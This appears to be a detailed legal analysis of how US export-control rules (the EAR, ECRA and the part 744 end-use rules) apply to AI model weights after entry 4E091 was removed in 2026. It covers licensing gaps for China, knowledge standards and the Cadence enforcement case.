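4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement, because a press release cannot amend the Code. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine the announcement. On 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Commerce had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised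 clients that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking transactions against it, including exports of covered weights.

A developer that sent covered weights abroad between 15 May 2025 and 19 November 2026, without a licence or an exception, may have broken a rule that was still in the regulations. Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case, and that GP10 could complicate matters for companies dealing in the same items. The developer could argue that the government had publicly promised not to enforce the rule, which is a strong defence, and a penalty seems unlikely.

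The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed entry 4E091. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept: a licence exception for companies that make advanced chips and related equipment, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Neither controls weights. The foreign direct product rule for weights could not have outlasted 4E091 anyway, because it covered only items that met that entry's description.

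The Bureau of Industry and Security now uses the terms "super intelligence" and "SI", so a search for any later control on weights should include them as well as "AI".

### How the regulations classify weights now

Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR after the removal of 4E091. They are most likely technology, and if so, they are now EAR99 unless another list entry describes them. A developer would then need no list-based licence to send the weights of an ordinary commercial model even to China. Embargoes and the end-use rules still apply.

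Other entries may cover some specialised models. For example, 4E001.c controls technology for developing "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If a company trained a model solely to write such tools, BIS could argue that its weights were technology for that purpose. The argument would be much weaker for a general model that can write hacking tools among many other things, because its weights are not for any particular purpose. A model built to operate a weapon might instead come under the State Department's rules.

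A developer that is unsure how its weights are classified can ask BIS for an official classification. For most frontier models, though, the classification no longer depends on how powerful the model is. Weights that took 10²⁷ operations to train and weights that took 10²² are both EAR99 if no other entry describes them.

### Whether BIS could list weights again

The regulations have no entry for model weights, but the statute may still allow one. ECRA's § 4812 authorises controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, and § 4813(a) directs the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on these provisions for the 2025 rule. ECRA defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, so if weights are technology, BIS can add them to the list without a new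 law.

BIS could also act quickly, because Section 4821(a) exempts its rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. BIS still read the provision this way in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a November rule on an unrelated subject. BIS must tell the responsible committees of Congress about changes to the EAR, but it does not need their consent. Congress can strike down a new rule by passing a joint resolution, which would also bar BIS from issuing a substantially similar rule. BIS removed 4E091 itself, so no such bar prevents it from restoring the entry.

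#### The emerging-technology process

ECRA also has a special procedure, in § 4817, for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The President sets up a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify these technologies. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. The process must include public notice and comment.

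Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must set appropriate controls on it. With some exceptions, it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. If the agencies identified frontier weights as an emerging technology, Commerce would therefore normally have to require a licence to send them to China, whether or not the recipient was military.

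Under § 4817(b)(1), Commerce can use interim controls, for instance by informing a particular person that an export needs a licence. Commerce relied on this provision for its June 2026 order to Anthropic. But the provision covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that requires notice and comment. Read literally, it allows an interim control only after the agencies have identified the technology through the full process. The government can answer that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for public comments. That is a reasonable argument about what Congress probably wanted, but it conflicts with the text.

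BIS asked for public comments on AI in November 2018, when it published 14 broad categories of possible emerging technologies. One was AI and machine learning, with neural networks among the examples. But BIS was asking how to identify such technologies, and the notice did not identify any. It is hard to treat the notice as the comment period for weights that developers trained years later.

Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using the procedure for technology described in section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects informational materials, among other things. If published weights count as informational materials, this could be a major obstacle to controlling them. It is less of an obstacle for weights that a developer keeps secret.

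#### The 2020 control on imagery software

BIS has used a quicker route for AI software before. In January 2020 it controlled software for training neural networks to recognise objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite images and similar data. It did so through the 0Y521 series, temporary list entries that BIS created in 2012, before ECRA. BIS can use the series when Commerce, with the agreement of Defense and State, finds that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it.

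The imagery entry, 0D521, took effect on the day BIS published it, and public comments came afterwards. It required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS described the software by what it did. A program had to have all of four features:

- an interface with which the user picks out examples of an object;
- a way of standardising the scale, colour and rotation of those examples;
- the ability to train a neural network on them;
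- the ability to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

Entries in the series last one year. BIS can extend them for two more years while the United States seeks agreement from other countries, and for longer only if a senior official decides that national security or foreign policy requires it. BIS extended the imagery entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time until 6 January 2023. The software was then due to become EAR99 unless BIS acted again.

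A similar entry for weights would be 0E521. The precedent shows that BIS could write one within its existing regulations and put it into force immediately, but not how BIS should describe the weights. BIS could define the imagery software narrowly because it had a single purpose. A general model has thousands, so a new entry would need a threshold based on computing power, test results or something else. The entry would also be temporary unless BIS replaced it, and other countries would have to adopt similar controls if the aim were to keep such models from a foreign military altogether.

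#### Doubts about the statute

In 2024, members of both parties in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given BIS express authority over certain AI systems. The bill suggests that its sponsors saw at least some uncertainty about whether ECRA already gave BIS that authority, though legislators also write bills to settle arguments that the government would probably win.

One doubt about BIS's authority to list weights is that they may be neither technology nor software, a question that remains unsettled. If they are neither, they are not an "item" under ECRA, and BIS could not fix that by listing them. Another doubt is that Congress wrote a careful procedure for emerging technologies in § 4817, and BIS would defeat its purpose if it could list the same technologies under § 4813(a) without public comment. Courts sometimes hold that a specific provision displaces a general one.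 But § 4817 has no language making its procedure the only way to control a new technology, and § 4813(a) has no exception for emerging ones. BIS has the stronger argument on both points, at least for unpublished weights that someone sends abroad.

No court has ruled on the matter, and one might not do so soon. Section 4821(a) exempts BIS from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A developer could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, perhaps as a defence against a penalty.

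The statute is a bigger problem for hosted access. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has viewed cloud computing as outside the EAR since 2009 and confirmed this in 2014. BIS also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule avoided this limit for rented chips abroad by controlling the export of the chips. BIS cannot do the same when a developer runs its model on chips in Virginia, because neither the chips nor the weights leave the country.

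## The military and intelligence end-use rules

The military end-use rule, § 744.21, is the obvious place in part 744 to look for controls on exports to a foreign army. It covers ordinary model weights bound for the Russian army but not for the Chinese army. A US company could knowingly send the unpublished weights of a commercial model to a Chinese army unit, and § 744.21 would not require a licence unless BIS had specifically told the company to get one.

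Other rules fill part of this gap. Most of them apply only if the sender has "knowledge" of the use or user, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Knowledge is often hard to prove, but even if the sender admits it, the government has no case under a rule that doesn't cover the item.

### Military uses and military users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* contains two prohibitions. For Belarus and Russia, it requires a licence to send any item subject to the EAR for a military end use or to a military end user. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it requires a licence for those uses and users only if the item is in Supplement No. 2 to part 744, a list of particular goods, software and technology. BIS draws the same distinction in § 744.1, the overview of part 744.

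The definitions are broad. "Military end use" includes building an item into anything on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons, or into the military items that BIS controls, most of which are in the "600 series" of its control list. It also includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of those items. A model that helps mechanics find faults in a fighter jet's engine would qualify, as would one that helps engineers design a torpedo.

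A "military end user" is any of the national armed services, the national guard, the national police or a government intelligence organisation, apart from the military-intelligence bodies that § 744.22 covers. These bodies count whatever they do with the item, so an army that wanted a model only for its payroll would still be a military end user. The definition also includes any person or entity whose functions are intended to support military end uses. An arms manufacturer clearly qualifies, and so do some university laboratories.

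Until 2020, § 744.21 covered military uses in China but not military users as such. The Bureau of Industry and Security added those users in *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020). It also lengthened the list of items and warned exporters to look harder at Chinese customers because of the country's "widespread civil-military integration".

BIS names some military users in its Military End-User List. The list is not exhaustive for users inside China, so exporters must also assess customers there that are not on it. The rules cover a Chinese military user outside China only if BIS has listed it. Listing does not widen the range of items covered, so a supplier to a company listed as a Chinese user needs a licence only for Supplement No. 2 items.

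### Why Supplement No. 2 leaves out ordinary weights

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces the list as it stood on 26 August 2026. The list includes depleted uranium, hydraulic fluids, machine tools, lasers, marine engines and aircraft parts. Every entry names an ECCN. EAR99 items have no ECCN, so unpublished weights that are EAR99 cannot be on the list or fall under the China half of § 744.21(a), whoever receives them and for whatever purpose.

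The supplement had no line for 4E091 either, although that entry was still formally in the regulations in August. Its section on computers has one line for hardware, two for software and none for technology, the category model weights most likely fall under.

A developer might still worry about the software line for ECCN 4D993, which covers, among other things, "software" that allows "the automatic generation of 'source codes'", because most large language models can write computer code. But the line ends with the words "specially designed for real time processing equipment", which most naturally limit everything before them. The government would also have to show that weights are software, contrary to the position BIS took in 2025.

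Some specialised models are more likely to be covered. The supplement includes 7E994, which covers technology for developing, producing or using navigation and avionics equipment, and 9E991, which covers the same kinds of technology for certain aircraft and engines. If a company trained a model only to navigate an aircraft, its weights might well be 7E994 technology rather than EAR99, and sending them to the Chinese air force would then require a licence. A general model that can answer questions about avionics is much harder to describe as technology "for" avionics.

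BIS last amended the supplement on 14 August 2026, in a rule on drones. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), the rule relaxed the ordinary list controls on some drones and their software but kept the military end-use controls. BIS has not treated weights this way, but it could do so by adding a low-level list entry that would have little effect on commercial customers and a line in Supplement No. 2 that would require a licence for military ones.

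The limit to Supplement No. 2 applies to the general prohibition in paragraph (a). Under paragraph (b), BIS can notify a company that it needs a licence for "any item" that poses an unacceptable risk of military use. If a shipment to a Chinese military user needs a licence for some other reason, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

### Military intelligence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the rule on military intelligence, covers all items subject to the EAR, not only listed ones, so it includes EAR99 weights. It applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

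BIS created the section in January 2021. In *Commerce Department Expands Controls on Military Intelligence End Uses and End Users*, Wiley noted at the time that the section covered EAR99 items that the military end-use rule did not. Wiley expected it to mainly affect China in practice, because other sanctions already restricted most of the countries involved.

This wide item scope applies only to a narrow class of users. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department and says that other Chinese bodies can qualify. China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, is not part of the armed services. The regulations cover civilian intelligence agencies under § 744.21 instead, where the Supplement No. 2 limit applies. EAR99 weights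 therefore need a licence if they go to an army intelligence bureau but not, under either of these sections, if they go to the civilian agency.

"Military-intelligence end use" covers only developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US Munitions List or the equivalent BIS entries, where those items are intended to support a military-intelligence body. It would include using a model to operate a listed surveillance system for the Intelligence Bureau, but not using it to summarise newspapers for the Bureau, because that involves no listed item. This limit matters a good deal when a contractor receives the weights, but less when the Bureau itself does, because supplying a military-intelligence end user is enough to trigger the rule.

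### Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons

Sections 744.2 to 744.4 also cover every item subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 744 Control Policy*, a copy of the part from March 2024, sets out their terms:

- **§ 744.2** covers items for nuclear explosive activities and for certain other nuclear work, such as separating isotopes. It exempts some uses in a list of close partner countries.
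- **§ 744.3** covers items for designing, developing, producing or using rocket systems and unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometres in Country Group D:4, which includes China. If the rocket or aircraft is meant to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, the range is irrelevant and the rule applies almost everywhere.
- **§ 744.4** covers items for designing, developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world.

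Section 744.3, which lawyers group with the weapons-of-mass-destruction rules, also covers a lot of conventional military work. It applies to long-range reconnaissance drones, and to cruise missiles with ordinary explosive warheads if they can fly 300 kilometres. If a Chinese drone manufacturer wanted a general model's EAR99 weights to help plan flights for such a drone, § 744.3 would require a licence but § 744.21 would not. Neither section would require one if the manufacturer wanted the weights for a small battlefield drone with a range of 40 kilometres, provided the drone was not meant to carry a weapon of mass destruction.

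### Help from US persons

The rules above control items, while section 744.6 controls what "US persons" do. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires them to have a licence to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work in specified places, or military-intelligence uses and users in the § 744.22 countries.

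Support includes moving items that are outside the EAR between foreign countries and performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of those uses or users. The word "service" matters for hosted models because a developer that lets a customer in Beijing query a model in Virginia probably exports nothing but still performs a service. If the developer knows that the customer is the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, § 744.6 would appear to require a licence for the subscription even though the weights never move.

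Section 744.6 does not cover support for ordinary military customers. A US engineer who adapts a model for a Chinese infantry unit, for example, does not "support" any of the uses or users it names. The State Department may still require approval, because its own rules cover some kinds of help with weapons. Section 744.6 applies only where no other agency has a licence requirement or prohibition.

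It is harder to say whether the rules cover work on published weights. The general definition of support has no exception for public information, and the exception in § 744.6 applies only to a set of provisions on advanced chip-making. On the text alone, a US engineer needs a licence to adapt a downloaded open model for Chinese military intelligence. But BIS wrote in 2024 that it had a "longstanding policy" of not applying these restrictions to activities relating to published material, and the engineer could rely on that statement. The government could answer that her work went beyond the published material because she provided a service and, if she trained the model further, produced new weights that nobody had published.

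### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can avoid arguments about what counts as military by naming the recipient on its Entity List. BIS adds an organisation when it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved, or risks becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury makes the decision.

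Each entry states which items need a licence. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so sending EAR99 weights to those recipients requires a licence whatever the intended use. For example, a company listed for its missile work cannot receive the weights without a licence, even for use in its accounts department.

The list covers only the organisations that BIS has found and named. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS added 143 between March and October 2025 but none in the first half of 2026. Another weakness is that the list does not automatically cover separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension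 until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed Chinese arms company's wholly owned software subsidiary is not automatically subject to its parent's licence requirement, though any plan to pass the weights to the parent would require a licence.

### How the rules compare

The table assumes that the weights are unpublished and that the sender knows the relevant facts. It omits licence requirements under other parts of the EAR, such as embargoes, and individual notices from BIS.

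| Rule | Countries | Items | Use or user | Are EAR99 weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.21(a)(1) | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Supplement No. 2 only | Military use or user | No |
| § 744.21(a)(2) | Belarus, Russia | All subject to the EAR | Military use or user | Yes |
| § 744.22 | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Groups E:1 and E:2 | All subject to the EAR | Military-intelligence use or user | Yes |
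| § 744.2 | Most countries, with exemptions for some partners | All subject to the EAR | Nuclear explosives and certain other nuclear work | Yes |
| § 744.3 | Group D:4, including China; almost everywhere for delivery of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | All subject to the EAR | Rockets and unmanned aircraft, usually with a range of 300 km or more | Yes |
| § 744.4 | Worldwide | All subject to the EAR | Chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
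| § 744.6 | Depends on the activity | Services, and items outside the EAR | US persons' support for the weapons above or for military intelligence | Covers services that use the weights, not their export |
| Entity List | Wherever the listed party is | As each entry states | Named party | Yes, if the entry covers all items |

### The 2024 proposals to widen the military rules

In July 2024 BIS proposed to remove the limit that keeps EAR99 weights out of the China rule. The proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have rewritten the military and intelligence rules. Covington's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024) describes it alongside a second BIS proposal, on foreign security services such as police, and a companion State Department proposal to expand that department's controls on defence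 services.

Under that proposal, § 744.21 would have covered every item subject to the EAR, and BIS would have removed Supplement No. 2. The rule would have applied to all of Country Group D:5 plus Macau instead of a short list of countries. Kelley Drye told clients in *BIS Proposed Rule Expands Scope of Military End Uses and Users* (2024) that EAR99 items would come under the military rule for the first time in most of these places. A US company would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to the Chinese tank brigade.

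BIS also planned to replace "military-intelligence end user" with "intelligence end user". The new category would have applied to 45 countries and included civilian agencies, such as China's Ministry of State Security, and private bodies working for them. US persons would have needed licences to support ordinary foreign armies as well as their intelligence arms.

The proposal was less sweeping for defence contractors. BIS intended to move organisations that merely support military end uses out of the definition of "military end user" and into a new category, "military-support end users". Exports to this group would have needed a licence only for items on the control list, so EAR99 weights sent to an arms company for general office work would have remained free of that requirement. If the company planned to use the weights to design a weapon, however, the separate military end-use test would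 have applied, and it would have covered all items.

The proposal would not have affected open-weight models. BIS proposed to include its policy on published material in the definition of support, and the item rules would still have applied only to items subject to the EAR.

Comments closed on 27 September 2024, and BIS has not adopted the changes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises a Commerce agenda that still listed the subject as a proposed rule, with a target date of August 2025. A year after that date, § 744.6 contained none of the proposed language, and BIS was amending the supplement it had proposed to remove. In November 2026, BIS used § 744.24, the section number intended for intelligence users, for the new rule on data centres.

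### The May 2025 statement on training models

On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS also explained how the existing end-use rules might apply to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025) circuits concerns training for companies with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It identifies three activities that may need a licence:

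- supplying advanced chips, or equipment containing them, to a data-centre operator that will use them for such training;
- changing the use or user of chips that an operator already has, so that they go to such training;
- providing support or services, as a US person, that may assist such training.

In each case the person must know that the resulting model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence end use or user. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese company is not enough. The statement does not mention ordinary military use. The data-centre rule of November 2026 dropped this link to weapons and intelligence and depends instead on how much computing power the centre supplies to such companies.

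The May 2025 statement deals with the inputs to training, though people sometimes cite it as a control on AI models. None of the three activities is the transfer of finished weights. If a US developer trains a model for its own purposes and later sends the weights to a Chinese company, its conduct does not fall under any of them unless it also helps the company train the model further.

The government could still use the statement's reasoning. BIS treats a chip in a data centre as intended for military intelligence if the model it trains will end up with a military-intelligence body, even though the chip never does. If sending the chip is closely enough connected to military intelligence, sending the finished model must be too. But § 744.22 already covers weights sent to a military-intelligence body, so the argument would help mainly where a company sends weights to an intermediary that will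 turn them into something else. The statement is also only guidance, so it cannot require a licence for a use or country that the regulations leave out.

In the last part of the statement, BIS warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no US rule. Once BIS had listed a company for all items, anyone sending it unpublished weights would need a licence.

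### A Chinese university laboratory

Suppose a US company plans to email the unpublished weights of a general-purpose model to a laboratory at a Chinese university. The weights are EAR99. The laboratory does some civilian research, but it also has a navy contract to design a quieter torpedo and has told the company that it wants the model for that project.

The company should check the Entity List first, since BIS has listed a number of Chinese universities with defence links. If the university is listed and its entry covers all items, the company needs a licence regardless of the torpedo. An entry on the Military End-User List would require a licence only for Supplement No. 2 items.

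If the university is on neither list, § 744.21 does not require a licence, because the weights are not in Supplement No. 2. The facts still fit the section's definitions well. Torpedoes are on the US Munitions List, so the project is a military end use, and the laboratory is probably a military end user because part of its work is intended to support such a use. If the laboratory were in Russia, the company would need a licence.

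Section 744.3 would require a licence if the laboratory were instead designing a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. Section 744.22 would require one if the laboratory were building a radio interception system for the Intelligence Bureau and the system were on the Munitions List.

A translation program for the Bureau's analysts would be harder to classify. If the program were not on any military list, the project would not meet the definition of a military-intelligence end use, but the government could argue that the weights were intended "in part" for the Bureau as a user. That argument would be strong if the laboratory planned to give the Bureau an adapted copy of the model, and weaker if it planned to use the model only to write a conventional program.

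Suppose the company also sends two US engineers to help the laboratory apply the model to the torpedo. Section 744.6 does not cover their help, because the project involves neither military intelligence nor a weapon of mass destruction. But the State Department regulates torpedo design, and helping a foreign laboratory with it is likely to be a defence service that needs the department's approval. The engineers could therefore be breaking the law by explaining how to use the model, even though the company was free to send it.

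## Proving knowledge of a military end use

Most of the end-use rules depend on the sender's "knowledge", so the government often has to prove what the sender knew. That was clear in the case of the Chinese laboratory that told its US supplier about a torpedo contract, but few customers doing military work would be so open.

### What the government must prove, and as of when

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, § 744.22, is typical. It requires a licence if, "at the time of the export", the sender has knowledge that the item is "intended, entirely or in part" for a military-intelligence use or user. Section 744.21, which matters for weights bound for Russia or Belarus, has almost identical wording.

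The sender itself must have the knowledge, so a customer that hides its plans well may be breaking the law while the sender is not. However, BIS warns exporters that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If a sales manager in Shanghai learns that the real customer is an army bureau, the company may be liable even if nobody at headquarters has heard of it.

The word "intended" requires more than a possible use. Almost any organisation could put a general-purpose model to some military use, but a sender who knows only that does not know that anyone intends to. The words "in part" help the government. If the sender knows that a customer will install a copy of the weights at an intelligence bureau, it is no defence that the customer wants them mainly for a shopping app.

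A case can depend on when the developer learned who the customer works for. If a developer sends weights on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the customer works for military intelligence, it did not break § 744.22 on Monday. Sending an improved version of the model on Wednesday would be a new export, and by then the developer would have the knowledge.

BIS brings civil cases and generally has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt.

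### The definition of knowledge

The definition of knowledge in § 772.1 starts with positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. A developer has positive knowledge if the customer says in writing that the weights are for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

Knowledge also includes "awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur, so a developer can have knowledge without being told outright. BIS or a court can infer this awareness if the developer consciously disregards known facts that point to the circumstance, or if it wilfully avoids learning such facts, for example by telling its sales staff never to ask what a customer wants the model for.

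The definition of knowledge depends on what the sender was aware of, and it contains no test of what a reasonable company would have realised. BIS's proposed rule *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have added one, treating a company as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. The regulations still had the older wording in August 2026, so a careless developer that honestly missed obvious clues has a defence that the proposal would have taken away.

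The 2004 proposal also gives some idea of how likely "high probability" has to be. BIS wanted to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and said this would not change its policy because, in its experience, companies already treated the two as the same. A defence lawyer would reply that a 55% chance is not a high probability in ordinary English. Either way, the standard is well below certainty but well above suspicion. Suppose a developer estimates in an internal memo that there is a one in five chance that a customer is buying for military intelligence. BIS could prove that the developer believed this and still lose, because one in five is not a high probability.

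BIS has sometimes described the standard more loosely. In its case against Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, it alleged "reason to know, or awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The second half of that phrase sounds like carelessness. But the definition treats "reason to know" as another way of saying "knowledge", so carelessness alone should not be enough. Cadence settled, so no court decided whether BIS had described its own rule correctly.

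### Civil penalties and criminal convictions

The basic offence in part 764 of the EAR, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, is doing anything the regulations prohibit. It has no knowledge requirement of its own, so BIS can penalise companies that did not know the law. KPMG (2026) describes a manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes, through distributors, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The manufacturer had no formal compliance programme and told BIS it was unaware of the licence requirement. BIS still imposed a $1.7 million penalty, but suspended all of it for a year and will waive it if the company commits no further violations.

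Knowledge matters even in a civil case under the military-intelligence rule, § 744.22, because a violation requires it. A developer that did not know its customer was buying for an intelligence bureau did not need a licence under the rule, so it did not violate it. If the developer did know, it needed a licence, and BIS can penalise it for exporting without one even if it had never heard of § 744.22.

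A criminal conviction also requires the government to prove that the defendant acted "willfully". Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which regulation it broke. The similar phrase "willful avoidance", in the definition of knowledge, refers to avoiding facts, not to knowing the law.

| Case against the sender | Must it have known about the use or user? | Must it have known it was breaking the law? |
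|---|---|---|
| Civil: item on the control list sent without a required licence | No | No |
| Civil: end-use rule such as § 744.22 | Yes, or been aware of a high probability | No |
| Criminal: end-use rule such as § 744.22 | Yes, or been aware of a high probability | Yes |

### Red flags for goods and for files

Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance in part 732, an exporter can rely on what a customer says unless it sees a warning sign, which BIS calls a "red flag", or a rule expressly requires a check. Once a red flag appears, the exporter must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the answers explain the red flag, it can go ahead. If they do not, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for instance by applying for a licence. If it goes ahead anyway, BIS may treat it as having had knowledge all along.

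The guidance does not change the EAR, so ignoring a red flag is not an offence in itself, but BIS can cite it as evidence of conscious disregard. A policy of not finding out is worse, because BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty.

BIS published 11 more red flags in its May 2025 *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It wrote these for chips, and most of the older ones for machinery and parts. Some of the flags apply equally well to a file, but others do not apply at all.

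| Red flag for goods | Value when the product is a file of weights |
|---|---|
| The customer is evasive about what it wants the product for | High |
| The customer will not disclose its headquarters or ultimate parent | High |
| The English and non-English versions of its website differ in worrying ways | High |
| It shares an address or senior managers with a listed organisation | High |
| The product does not suit its business, such as a bakery ordering lasers | Low for a general model, which almost any business could use |
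| It declines installation or training | Low, since technical customers often prefer to set up models themselves |
| Its data centre lacks the power or cooling for the chips it ordered | Some: a buyer with nowhere to run a model may be buying it for somebody else |
| It orders more than it could need | None, because one copy can supply a whole army |
| The shipping route or packaging is odd | None |

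When a customer orders 500 machines of a particular size and voltage, the seller learns a good deal about the customer's plans. An order for model weights contains much less information, so the developer has to rely mostly on what it knows about the customer.

A developer could reasonably add some red flags of its own, such as a supposed retailer that asks for help training the model on radar images, or one that needs it to run on a classified network. BIS has no list of red flags for weights. Its one red flag about them, the warning to cloud companies, has had nothing to apply to since BIS removed ECCN 4E091.

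The May 2025 guidance also recommends that suppliers find out who ultimately owns a customer and when it was incorporated, and get a signed certificate stating the end user and the intended use. The customer should also certify that it will not send the chips on for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers of model weights could do the same. BIS also suggests data centre visits or independent audits, but these are less useful for weights because an inspector can count chips but cannot tell whether someone has copied a file.

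A certificate protects an honest seller, but it gives little protection to a seller with good reason to think it false. Lawyers disagree with BIS about how much checking is enough. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, advise that once red flags are present, a company can safely proceed only if its checks establish that evasion will not happen. BIS asks only that the company can explain or justify the red flags. The lawyers' advice is sensible for a client that wants to avoid trouble, but it overstates the legal duty.

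Companies may still have reason to be cautious. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) read the May guidance as preparation for more cases based on high probability, including some under the military-intelligence rule.

### The evidence against Cadence

The Cadence case is an example of proving knowledge when some of the product is downloaded software. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which is led by the Central Military Commission. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using US components in supercomputers that the US government believed supported nuclear explosive simulation. Cadence kept supplying the university for years under the customer name Central South CAD Center.

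According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company's own records included the following:

- On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to the university would now need licences.
- Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer by its other name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".
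- In 2016, an employee of the Chinese subsidiary told a sales meeting that the US government had "embargoed" the university over its supercomputers.
- In 2019, an employee had a weekly email recalled and sent round again without its reference to the Chinese army.

Cadence's staff had also installed equipment on the university's campus, and university personnel had downloaded software and design technology from Cadence's portals. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for 'Reason to Know'* lists more ordinary clues from the settlement: the customer and the university shared personnel, and the customer's address closely matched the campus's.

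Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties, even though employees in China had concealed the customer's identity from other Cadence staff, including those responsible for export compliance. In the civil case, BIS (2025) imposed a $95 million penalty for 58 violations, 56 of which involved products worth about $45 million. The agencies credited part of each payment against the other, so the total was more than $140 million.

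Nearly all of this evidence would exist even if the product had been a file of weights, because it came from emails, presentations, contracts and addresses, and none of it depended on a customs form. The case is therefore good evidence that knowledge can be proved when a product is delivered digitally.

The Cadence case was easier to prove than many cases involving weights would be. Because the university was on the Entity List, the government had to show that Cadence knew who the customer was, but not what the customer would do with the software. For an unlisted recipient under § 744.22, the government would have to prove knowledge of a link to military intelligence. Cadence had also dealt with the university for years and sent people to its campus, which left far more records than a developer would leave by selling one copy of a model through a website.

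### Whether the bar is too high for weights

Robert May argues that it is, in the National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* (2025), a paper from a policy centre linked to the University of Virginia. May accepts that the catch-all rules cover military uses of AI software in theory, but calls it "near-impossible in practice" to demonstrate knowledge when people exchange code, weights or smaller models distilled from larger ones. The paper's examples include public code repositories, open-weight models, and closed weights that people pass on through encrypted storage or private channels. (It also describes the rules as covering software "specially designed" for training models. Neither § 744.21 nor § 744.22 has that limit.)

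These examples involve different problems. Open weights are outside the EAR, so proof of the developer's knowledge makes no difference. If someone passes on closed weights through a private channel, the transfer is hard to detect. Once investigators find it, they may easily show what the sender knew, because people usually have a reason for hiding a transfer. May's argument therefore applies only to a private transfer that investigators have found and whose sender denies knowing about the army.

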